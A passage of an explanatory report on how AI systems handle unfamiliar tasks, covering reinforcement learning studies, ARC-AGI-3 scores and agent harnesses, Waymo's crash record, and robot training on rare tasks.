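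Supervised training on the best dataset beat reinforcement learning, but 90% of the solutions in that dataset came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, and the other 10% came from a larger model. This result doesn't make reinforcement learning unnecessary, because supervised training was largely passing on what reinforcement learning had found. For models that handle images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also offers an explanation based on the data, and proposes filtering the supervised examples to narrow the gap between the two methods.

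### New abilities or more reliable ones

Reinforcement learning might teach a model new ways to reason, or it might only make the model use its existing ways more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to find out which by giving models many attempts at each problem. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them on every benchmark when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

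Suppose the original model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems on one attempt. Training raises the chance to 80% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 2% to 40%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the original model has about a 92% chance of solving each one, while the trained model almost certainly solves the first and never solves the second.

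Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to the hardest arithmetic problems the original model could solve. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution used valid reasoning. They conclude that the reinforcement learning of the time sharpened abilities the original model already had. Training on a stronger model's solutions did add new abilities.

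This finding is less damaging to the learned-procedure view than it looks. The original model also acquired its abilities through training, on a vast range of text, so the finding concerns which stage of training supplies them. An engineer at Contoso gains a lot from a model that succeeds on the first attempt instead of the hundredth. The main difficulty is still with tasks that need a method the original model almost never tries. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can produce abilities beyond those of the original model if developers arrange the problems in a suitable order.

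### Building long solutions from short ones

There is now a mathematical explanation for why the order of problems matters. Suppose a model solves ten-step problems half the time. If it solves a 200-step problem by chaining 20 such blocks, and each succeeds or fails independently, its chance of success is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. If the developer rewarded only correct answers to 200-step problems, the model would almost never receive a reward.

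Now suppose the developer starts with ten-step problems and trains the model until it solves 99% of them. The model would then complete two ten-step blocks in a row about 98% of the time, so 20-step problems would provide plenty of reward. Once the model is reliable at 20 steps, it can move on to 40, and after five doublings the problems are more than 200 steps long.

*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a more elaborate version of this works. The learner divides long problems into shorter ones by itself, learns to solve them, and combines the solutions. The starting model must succeed reasonably often on short blocks, but its success at full length may be exponentially rarer. The paper also studies supervised training in which the learner can ask for the correct intermediate result at any step. The number of requests grows more slowly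 than any power of the problem's length, while labelling every step requires a number of labels at least proportional to that length.

The proof assumes that every step follows the same rule and that a compact record of the current state contains everything the next step needs. It also doesn't cover randomness. Moving 20 services to Contoso Identity might roughly fit these assumptions, if each service needs the same procedure and the agent keeps good notes. Working out how the library behaves would not fit them, because the agent doesn't yet know the rule. The theorem therefore helps with longer tasks, which many of the small networks handled poorly, but not with unfamiliar rules.

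### Learning from one task to the next

An agent that works for one company meets many related tasks, so it could learn about the company's systems as it goes. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of learning with simple text games. An agent plays ten games in a row that share a hidden pattern, and it keeps the record of earlier games in its input. In one version, the agent guesses a number between 1 and 1,000 and learns after each guess whether the target is higher or lower. Halving the range each time finds any number within ten guesses. But the target is always 592, 781 or 926, so an agent that notices this needs at most three guesses.

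GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to detect the regularity and began later games by halving the full range again. In another version, Gemini detected that all the earlier targets lay between 1,461 and 2,278, but its first guess was still 5,365, the middle of the permitted range. Telling a model the regularity sometimes lowered its score, because it applied the regularity too rigidly and broke the rules of the game. These aren't the strongest current models, but the games are very easy.

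The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning. When they rewarded it for single games, it played better overall but usually did not improve from the first game of a series to the last. When they rewarded it for the whole series, it learned to use what it had found out in earlier games. On number guessing, its total score over ten games was then 5.78, compared with 3.36 after training on single games and 2.23 before this training. Across the six games, training on whole series beat training on single games by 39% on average.

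Mittal and colleagues trained the model on three games and tested it on a fourth to see whether that habit would carry over. The table compares its total scores with those of a model trained on all four.

| Game in the test | Before training | Trained on the other three | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.97 | 3.57 | 7.92 |
| Hangman | 4.68 | 5.65 | 8.55 |
| Word ladder | 4.58 | 5.15 | 8.89 |
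| Secretary (when to accept a candidate) | 4.76 | 4.84 | 9.54 |

The average gain on an unpractised game was 14%. That is between 2% and 25% of what the model gained when its training included the game. Some of the gain may reflect better play in general, since the model's score on number guessing still fell slightly between the first game and the last. Three games are very few compared with the thousands of tasks in the regression studies, so more variety might well help. At this scale, though, training on the game itself helped far more than training on other games.

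### Training by reward from the start

Developers now teach a model to predict text first and to reason afterwards. In 2025, Seungwook Han and colleagues argued that this ties the model's reasoning to the particular knowledge in its training text, and noted that leading models struggled with simple algorithms in obscure programming languages. They proposed using rewards to train a model to reason from the beginning, on artificial tasks of increasing difficulty. The model would see only a little text at a time, so that it could not rely on accidental patterns, and would look up facts in a separate memory.

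Their main precedent is Go. AlphaGo began by imitating human games, and its successor AlphaZero surpassed it after learning only from games against itself. One side wins every game of Go, so even a beginner playing itself earns some reward. But a network that writes random text will almost never solve a reasoning problem, so the proposal depends on starting with very easy tasks. It also depends on artificial tasks teaching something useful for real ones, and the LatentGym results suggest that such transfer can be weak. Part of the original motivation is also weaker now that the strongest coding agent solves nearly all of its exercises in Brainfuck.

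### Planning inside trained networks

High scores on new tasks don't show what a network is doing internally. The most direct evidence that a network has learned a procedure comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network to play Sokoban, without giving it a search algorithm or a model of the game's rules. The network solved more levels when given extra time to compute before its first move, as one would expect of a planner. In 2024, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues found that a network of the same type sometimes paced back and forth in complex situations, apparently to gain time to compute.

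In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for the plans themselves. For each square of the board, they trained a simple classifier to predict, from the network's internal activity, the direction from which the player would next step onto the square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed whole routes before the network had made the moves. The routes became more accurate as the network computed for longer, and they grew forwards from the boxes as well as backwards from the targets. When the researchers changed the activity to represent a different route, the network usually followed the new one, which indicates that the plans helped to cause its behaviour.

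This is strong evidence that training by reward can produce search that nobody programmed. It is weaker evidence for general reasoning, because the network learned to plan in a single game whose rules never changed. Its designers also chose an architecture that suits the task, with an internal grid matching the board and several rounds of computation for each move. The learned procedure worked on larger boards after Taufeeque and colleagues modified the network to accept them, and it solved some levels very different from those in training. But it represents plans as pushes and steps on squares, so it could not plan anything else.

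Language models can also plan ahead. Anthropic's study of the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that when the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it often had candidate rhyme words active before it began the second line. Changing those words made it write a different line that led up to the new rhyme. Such a plan covers only a few words, and rhyming couplets are common in training text. An agent investigating an unfamiliar library, however, has to plan a series of tests and revise the plan after each result.

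## Games with unknown rules as a test of all three views

A video game without instructions poses a small version of the same problem. The player has to press buttons, work out what they do, guess the aim and plan how to reach it. The best-known tests of this ability belong to the ARC-AGI series, which grew out of Chollet's grid puzzles. ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet co-founded, runs the tests and a yearly contest.

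### Why training examples do not cover the puzzles

According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest, every puzzle follows a different logic and requires only Core Knowledge, such as the idea of an object and simple arithmetic. Knowing many facts is therefore little help, and a solver that has learned one puzzle's rule still has to discover the next. ARC Prize also keeps some puzzles hidden, including 100 that *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes as "used to assess overfitting", meaning to check whether a system does well only on the puzzles its developers could see.

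Language models' scores on the first version of ARC-AGI rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7% on hidden puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, so practice with the format probably helped, but the model still had to find new rules. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, followed in 2025.

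These puzzles supply all the evidence at the start, but in ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, the agent has to collect it. The agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and up to seven possible actions, with no explanation of either and no stated goal. In the game LS20, for example, the agent carries a symbol that has to match a target. One marker rotates the symbol, another changes its colour, energy is limited, and each refuelling station works only once. The agent can learn all this only by trying actions and seeing what happens. Later levels combine the same rules in harder ways.

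The 25 public games have 183 levels in total. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 other games, which it calls semi-private, and reserves another 55 for its contest.

### Scoring by the number of actions

ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games for the first time. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, give the scoring formula. If a game has L levels and the agent gets through the first k of them, its score is

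(1·r₁ + 2·r₂ + … + k·r_k) / (1 + 2 + … + L),

where r for each level is the square of the human baseline divided by the agent's number of actions. An r above 1.15 counts as 1.15, and the total cannot exceed what the agent would get for completing the same levels at human speed.

In a game with six levels, the denominator is 21. An agent that completes all six in twice as many actions as people scores 25%. One that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29%. One that completes only the first level, in twice as many actions as people, scores 1.2%. A rise from 25% to 100% can therefore come entirely from using fewer actions, and an agent that scores below 1% may still have learned something.

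A score of 100% is also better than most people achieve, because the baseline leaves out players who failed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of play that the average human tester scored 48%.

The formula counts only actions in the game, so an agent can think for as long as its budget allows. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in one run that cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if the run covered the 55 semi-private games once. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. In terms of Chollet's definition of intelligence, the score accounts for an agent's experience in the game but not for the knowledge it brings from training.

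### From 0.5% to 100% in nine months

At launch, the best verified score on the semi-private games was 0.51%, according to an earlier announcement by the Schema team, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays alongside the models' reasoning. In one common failure, "True Local Effect, False World Model", a model noticed what an action did nearby but drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked. Models also abandoned correct hypotheses and kept wrong ones.

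The table shows the later scores. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, uses the company's own system for keeping the model's reasoning between moves.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | – |
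| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The scores up to September are for semi-private games. The December scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. The report does not name the set of games, though ARC Prize normally uses the semi-private set for such comparisons.

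Scores on public games tend to be higher than scores on hidden games and are easier to misread. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on public games with the standard harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a March score of 50.2% for an outside team's agent that searched its game logs and wrote Python scripts. Leading models then scored below 1% on hidden games. Both the games and the harness differed, so the gap does not measure the effect of either.

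### Letting a model remember

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and completed a Pokémon game. OpenAI's researchers examined its attempts and found two causes outside the model. The standard harness kept the model's past moves and brief notes but deleted its private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game again each time. The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A full screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, the model could see at most about 42 past screens.

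OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep the model's reasoning and the other, called compaction, to summarise a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. Neither setting included advice on how to investigate a game.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in this explanation, since it recommends that developers use its own software interface. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* supports it. With the standard harness, the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on its reasoning setting. With the provider adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning, so keeping its earlier work helped the model more than thinking longer about each move.

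OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning kept, but the standard harness deletes it after every step. The low scores may therefore partly measure how well a model copes with memory loss it wasn't trained for. ARC Prize defends the harness as a fair comparison between companies, and argues that a future general intelligence should solve the games under these conditions. Scores from the provider adapter are more informative for someone deploying an agent, who would not choose to delete its reasoning.

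### Telling a model how to investigate

Schema is a harness that goes beyond memory by having the model write each game's rules as a program that predicts the next screen from the current screen and an action. This is a form of program induction in which the language model supplies the candidate rules.

The harness replays every recorded move through the program and reports which predictions were wrong. In one example, the program predicted 138 of 139 moves correctly. The model examined the one error and revised the rules, and the program then predicted all 139 correctly. Checking the whole record matters because a change that fixes the latest error can make predictions of earlier moves wrong. When the researchers removed this check, one revision improved predictions on the current level of a game but lowered agreement with the full record from 97.7% to 65.2%.

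Once the program is good enough, the model can search for a plan inside it without using any actions in the game. On one level of LS20, a standard search examined 795 different situations and found a plan of 15 moves. The harness carries out the plan one move at a time and cancels the remaining moves if a result differs from the program's prediction. For instance, a program with no rule for the colour marker predicted that a key would stay orange, but the key turned blue. The model then had to decide what to investigate next, because Schema does not prescribe the order of the work.

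In July, Zeng and colleagues reported scores of 99% with Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. They reran low-scoring games with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. Their September paper gives scores without that advantage, ranging from 86.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 99.2% for Claude Fable 5. The researchers did not change any model's weights.

Putting these figures beside OpenAI's gives a rough breakdown for GPT-5.6 Sol, with each test at its maximum reasoning setting.

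| Harness | Score on public games |
|---|---|
| Standard | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept, long histories summarised | 38.3% |
| Codex, which adds files and the ability to run code | 62.3% |
| Schema | 96.7% |

Memory and ordinary coding tools account for about 49 of the 83 points gained, and the method Schema supplies accounts for the other 34. The breakdown is approximate because two teams ran these tests.

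Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of Schema to see which ones helped. They used Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that took people the most actions. The full system scored 72.9%. The score fell to 58.8% when the model kept its rules in prose instead of a program, to 62.3% without the check against past moves, and to 59.2% without the planning tools. The largest drop, to 52.4%, came from letting a plan continue after a wrong prediction. In one case, the agent assumed it could use a refuelling station twice, continued for 42 moves after its first wrong prediction, and ran out of energy.

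The most valuable part of the design in this test was a simple rule about when to stop and think. Such a rule would also be useful outside games. A coding agent that stopped to think at the first unexpected response from Contoso Identity would avoid building on a mistaken idea of how the library behaves.

### What newer models do without being told

GPT-6 Astra, without being told to, did some of what Schema prescribes. ARC Prize found that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic rules, in a shorthand it invented for each game. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", was a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms. Others recorded the positions of controls, the direction the player faced and what the player was carrying.

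When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, the model built small sets of tools for individual games. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for guards that moved. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened. Nobody had told the model to build these tools, but the harness, called PRO-LONG, also gave it a full record of its play to search.

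The notes do not prove that symbolic rules caused the high scores, because ARC Prize read replays and did not test the model without its shorthand. But with the standard harness, the model could keep a plan from one move to the next only by writing it down, so the notes probably helped there. With the provider adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that even successful AI systems would need many more actions than people.

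Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, tested more directly whether a designed method still adds anything. They compared four ways of playing the public games: reasoning directly, having the player write a program of the rules, letting the player ask a separate builder for one, and repairing the program automatically after a wrong prediction. In an updated study with four newer models, two from the GPT-6.2 family and two Claude models (Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2), every combination of model and method averaged at least 98.68%, which left almost no room for a higher score. Writing a program still reduced the number of actions for the GPT-6.2 models, and automatic repair did so for the Claude models.

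The Claude models did not write the rules as a program unless prompted, and they scored about as well. Astra's approach is therefore apparently not the only way for a strong model to handle these games.

A designed method can also be expensive. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports that Schema and a similar harness scored about the same as the PRO-LONG approach but used 4.2 to 5.8 times as many billed tokens. PRO-LONG logs everything and retrieves only the relevant parts, and Strands Agents uses this approach in its own product.

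### The 2026 contest

Contest entries run offline on limited hardware, which excludes the largest commercial models. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on private puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Four teams passed 85%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the strongest systems in detail. The system used an open language model with 176 billion parameters, which Frieder compressed to fit the permitted hardware. It scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the contest's public leaderboards, which are separate from the private results that decide the prizes.

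For the puzzles, several agents independently wrote and tested programs, and another agent inspected and revised their answers. For the games, each agent tested its hypotheses with short series of actions and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games, though one chosen entry in each contest used a version of the model with extra reinforcement learning. The paper attributes the results to many complementary choices rather than to any single component.

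*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes the other extreme, a system called AlexNot that has no neural network. AlexNot searches for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples. It changes and selects candidates over many rounds, guided by hand-written pattern detectors based on Core Knowledge. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Each puzzle took about 30 seconds of ordinary computing and cost $0.000035.

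The neural system that won in 2025 scored 24.03%, and combining it with AlexNot gave a score of 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. The symbolic search therefore seems to have solved some puzzles that the network missed, although the two scores may not cover the same puzzles. Case and Danger do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI. Their result shows that a small designed search can solve some new problems with very little compute, but that most of the puzzles need something more.

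### How well each view explains the scores

Schema's results are the best evidence here for the built-in view. The model already had notes and code, but its score rose from about 62% to 97%, with the same weights, when designers supplied a method for forming and testing rules. A supporter could conclude that training had provided the knowledge but not a reliable procedure for using it.

The models of mid-2026 needed designers to supply the method, but this soon changed. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on hidden games with memory alone. On *DiG-bench*, a set of text games with hidden rules, Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern, with Schema helping Astra most when the model did less reasoning by itself. At medium effort, Astra won 19 of the 21 public games with Schema, compared with 11 in a basic harness. At high effort it won 20 instead of 16, and at maximum effort 21 instead of 19.

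Designers still contribute something important. The three models scored under both harnesses did about 30 to 48 points worse when the harness erased their reasoning. But stored reasoning is working memory, and it does not give an agent a way to choose which hypothesis to test. The result supports building in memory and tools much more strongly than building in a method of reasoning.

The learned-procedure view fits the rise in scores under the standard harness well. The best score went from 0.5% to 81.2% in under nine months, and newer training must account for most of this, since the harness does not tell a model how to play. Astra's unprompted rules, plans and checks are also what we would expect to see from a learned procedure. The scores do not show how general that procedure is, because companies have not said how much of the training involved similar games.

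On the coverage view, models may do well now because their training has begun to include this kind of task. The dates fit this explanation. In Zeng and colleagues' figures, no model whose training data ended before the March launch scored above 7.8% on the semi-private games with the standard harness. Claude Opus 5, whose data ended in May, scored 30.2%, and GPT-6 Astra, whose data ended in April, scored 62.7%. Both models were also newer and stronger in other ways, so the dates alone cannot show that training on such tasks raised their scores.

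In Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 96.7% on the public games with no change to its weights, so it must already have had most of the ability it needed. Its training data ended in February, a month before the launch, and included little or nothing of the finished games, although ARC Prize had released a preview earlier. Coverage of these games in the training data cannot easily explain the same model's rise from 13.3% to 96.7%.

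A more plausible explanation is that training covered the underlying skills. Writing short programs, searching through moves and finding the error in a prediction are common in a coding model's training. A supporter of the learned-procedure view would accept this too, and call the combination of those skills a general method.

### Practice on similar games and the limits of hidden sets

A hidden set can rule out the simplest form of memorising. A model can't repeat a stored solution to a game it has never seen, so Astra must have worked out the rules of the semi-private games as it played. Public games can't rule out this kind of memorising. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people and agents have submitted nearly a million scorecards for them since the preview. Harness designers can also look at the public games while deciding what to build.

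An experiment by Bedi (2026) illustrates how much a model can benefit from information about a game. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a fairly small model, scored 96.42% on the public games after learning from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written about them. This information was in the model's input, but similar material in a training set could have the same effect without anyone noticing.

A hidden set cannot rule out practice on games of the same kind. The hidden games share the 64-by-64 grid, the small set of actions and the reliance on Core Knowledge. A developer could generate thousands of games with those features, each with different rules, and train a model to investigate them. The model would then be handling new games of a familiar kind, much as the transformers that learned to fit any weighted sum handled new sums. In LatentGym, practising a game helped a small model at that game far more than practising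 other games did, so practice on games similar to those in the test could make a large difference.

The semi-private games are also only partly secret, because ARC Prize has to send them to the developer's servers to test a commercial model. Contest entries run offline and avoid this exposure, which makes their lower scores valuable as evidence.

Games in a different format are a better test of whether the ability is general. DiG-bench appeared in August 2026, four months after Astra's training data ended. It shows the player short strings of letters, numbers and symbols instead of coloured grids. In some levels, players must discover a rule by experiment and use it to classify strings. In the basic harness, Astra won up to 19 of the 21 public games. Across all 70 games, including 49 that are not public, Claude Opus 5 won 71.4% and GPT-5.5 won 25.7%. The models that improved on ARC-AGI-3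 also improved on these quite different games, which counts against the idea that they had only practised the ARC format.

Astra did less well in a larger world. *MazeBench*, which appeared in July, has 256 connected rooms and 100 gems to collect. After 20,673 actions, Astra had found 23 gems in Codex and 30 with Schema. By then it had to reuse discoveries made thousands of moves earlier, and Schema's program kept them in a form it could run. Astra learned how the player slides on ice and, about 25,000 actions later, used that rule in another room to plan a 38-move route that went exactly as predicted. The median for the 50 best human players was 29 gems, so Astra was competitive with people, but it left most of the puzzles unsolved.

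All these games are also easier to learn by experiment than much real work. ARC Prize notes that the rules of ARC-AGI-3 are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and that the goals are fixed. A single wrong prediction therefore proves that a rule is wrong. One refused request to a software service proves much less, because a network fault may have caused it. An agent can also restart a level after a bad experiment, whereas an engineer may be unable to undo a test that gave the wrong service access to customer records.

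## Rare cases in driving, robotics and office work

ARC Prize made its games unfamiliar on purpose, but on roads and in offices, unusual situations arise unplanned. When an agent fails in one, the cause is often unclear. Its training may have included too few examples of the situation (a lack of coverage), it may have misread what was in front of it (poor perception), or it may have had the facts it needed and drawn the wrong conclusion (poor reasoning).

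The best evidence of why an agent failed is what fixes the failure. If more examples of the task help, gaps in the training data were at least part of the problem. If a clearer view of the scene helps, the problem was perception. If the agent succeeds when it has longer to think but no new information, the problem was reasoning.

### Waymo's crash record and the freeway closure

By the end of June 2026, taxis run by Alphabet's Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo estimates that they were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas, or 82% fewer. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo's cars, or one every 1.5 million miles, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. The count includes crashes that were another driver's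 fault.

Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) have also found a lower crash rate for Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), that was 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same places and years, although Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate in Austin. With only 64 crashes across four cities, the result for any single city is much less certain than the overall result.

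On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *Fortune* reported that several cars had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. It said there were no injuries or collisions.

The 82% figure covers only injury crashes, so the cars could enter closures every week without changing it, provided no one was hurt. A good average can also include dangerous failures. Suppose a certain kind of scene occurs once in five million miles, so that the fleet has met it about 54 times. If the cars had injured someone every time, those crashes would account for 54 of the 185, and the overall reduction would still be 82%. Human drivers might have handled all 54 scenes without trouble and still had far more crashes overall because of tiredness, drink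 or distraction.

Cars that run the same software are also likely to make the same mistake one after another, which may be why several of them entered the closure. Human drivers who reach a confusing closure decide separately, and most of them probably get it right.

The record is weaker evidence about the rarest accidents. If human drivers have a certain kind of accident once in 100 million miles, they would have had about 2.7 of them in the distance Waymo's cars covered. A fleet no safer than people would still have had none about 7% of the time, so a clean record would not prove much. Quartz (2026) also reported analysts' caution about an earlier version of the data, which covered only urban roads that the company had mapped in advance. Such a map would be out of date at a new construction closure.

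The public facts do not show whether the cars at the closure failed to detect the barriers or detected everything and misjudged what it meant. Driving around a stationary vehicle is often right if it has broken down, but wrong if police have parked it there to stop traffic. A policy that treated the patrol cars as ordinary obstacles would make the same kind of error as a coding agent that treats Contoso Identity as OAuth.

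### Driving decisions with written reasons

NVIDIA built Alpamayo-R1 (2025) to handle such scenes by adding reasoning. The model writes a short explanation connecting the scene to what the car should do, such as slowing down because workers have closed the lane ahead, and produces a path for the car. NVIDIA trained it on driving examples paired with such explanations, then used reinforcement learning to make its explanations and actions agree. In the company's own comparison, the model planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases than a version that produced only the path.

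That is a modest gain, and more accurate planning does not necessarily mean fewer crashes. The design also combines two of the views, since designers decided that the model should give reasons and training determined how it reasons. The quality of those reasons is limited by how well the model perceives the scene. If it does not recognize the cars ahead as police cars, it may write a sensible explanation for driving around them.

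### Robots with few demonstrations

Robot training data has a long tail too, because people record many demonstrations of simple actions, such as picking up a bowl, and few of unusual ones. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Majority*, reproduced this imbalance in a simulator with ten household tasks. They trained a small model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. With 38 to 47 demonstrations of each task, it succeeded in about 52% of attempts. When they kept all 46 demonstrations of the most common task but cut the others, down to five for the rarest, average success fell to 26.5%.

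Showing the robot the rare demonstrations more often helped little. At the strongest setting the researchers tried, the rarest task came up in training more than half as often as the most common one, up from about a ninth as often, but success rose only to 27.1%. Two milder settings lowered it slightly. Repeating five demonstrations does not show the robot any new positions or movements.

To find out where the robot failed, Zhu and colleagues divided each attempt into two stages, reaching the object and everything after. On the seven rarer tasks, the uneven data made the robot about four times as likely to fail to reach the object and about 1.6 times as likely to fail later. The worst case was putting a bowl on top of a cabinet. With eight demonstrations instead of 47, the robot failed to reach the bowl in 93% of attempts, up from 10%, and its success rate fell from 52% to zero.

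This is closer to a gap in training coverage than to the loss of spatial reasoning that the paper describes, because the robot does not work out a route by trying alternatives. It has seen too few examples that link the bowl's position to the correct arm movement. Putting a wine bottle on a rack is hard as well as rare, since the robot succeeded in only 11% of attempts even after 38 demonstrations.

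The paper's remedy is to make new training examples from common demonstrations. It takes the part in which the arm approaches an object, replaces that object with one from a rare task, and labels the result with an instruction such as "approach the wine bottle". The approach is the easiest part to reuse because the robot has not yet touched anything, so the new object's weight and shape hardly matter.

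Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies*, studied what a robot pays attention to. In one test, an object stood on each side of a container, and training included up to 20 times as many demonstrations with one object as with the other. The greater the imbalance, the more often the robot set off towards the common object when the instruction named the rare one. Hiding the relevant parts of the image strengthened this tendency. When the researchers swapped which object was common, the preference changed sides, so the robot was not simply biased to the left or right. A robot in an earlier study also selected the wrong skills despite having the right ones, but the cause there was unfamiliar combinations of instructions.

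Chen and colleagues changed the training without adding demonstrations. For each example, their method hides the tenth of the image that matters most to both the instruction and the action, then compares the robot's output with and without it. Training rewards actions that depend on the hidden part, most strongly for the rarest tasks. The table gives average success rates on the same ten tasks used in the other study. The last two columns are averages of the paper's figures for individual tasks.

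| Training | All ten tasks | Three most common | Seven rarest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven data | 41% | 60% | 33% |
| With added approach examples (Zhu and colleagues) | 45% | 69% | 35% |
| With parts of the image hidden (Chen and colleagues) | 53% | 75% | 44% |
| Full data | 57% | 69% | 52% |

Hiding parts of the image closed most of the overall gap, but it helped the common tasks at least as much as the rare ones. On the four rarest tasks, success rose only from 21% to 28%, compared with 46% for the full data. Perception therefore explains part of the failure, since better use of the same images helped, and missing coverage explains much of the rest. The two studies also started from different success rates (26.5% and 41%) on the same uneven data, so comparing methods within one study is safer than comparing them across the two.

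The added approach examples cover more situations, and the hidden images make the robot use its existing data better, but neither remedy adds inference at run time. A robot with either improvement would have no way to investigate a latch that nobody had demonstrated.

More practice on a task in the training set does not always help. In *Athena-WBC*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for an 80 kg humanoid robot to copy recorded human movements. Even a controller trained only on the failed movements still could not perform some that the robot was physically able to make. These were mostly rapid changes of direction and poses that are hard to balance.

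The researchers traced these failures to the training method. The usual reward penalizes effort and sudden changes, which keeps the robot's movements smooth but discourages the force a quick turn needs. In balancing poses, an untrained robot falls over before it can learn anything useful. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained one specialist controller without those penalties and another under altered gravity that gradually returned to normal. They then combined the specialists with a general controller using DAgger, a method in which a learner acts and an expert corrects it. The final controller recovered more of the failed movements and copied new ones more accurately.

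This result complicates the coverage view, because counting examples would not have revealed the problem. It doesn't support the built-in view either, since the designers' changes were to the reward and the practice conditions. Jiang and colleagues also cite another system, OmniTrack, which handled many difficult movements with a single controller after its designers had corrected the recordings to suit the robot's body. On Jiang and colleagues' heavier robot, that approach did not work reliably for the hardest movements.

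### Easy questions that models answer unreliably

Language models can also score well on average and still fail in surprising ways. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model must count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

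The questions form 136 families of four. The researchers started each family with a question that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries, then added closely related versions. On a single try, the best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Given several tries, they found a right answer in every family. But when a model had to answer every version correctly on every try, they passed only 85.8% of the families on average.

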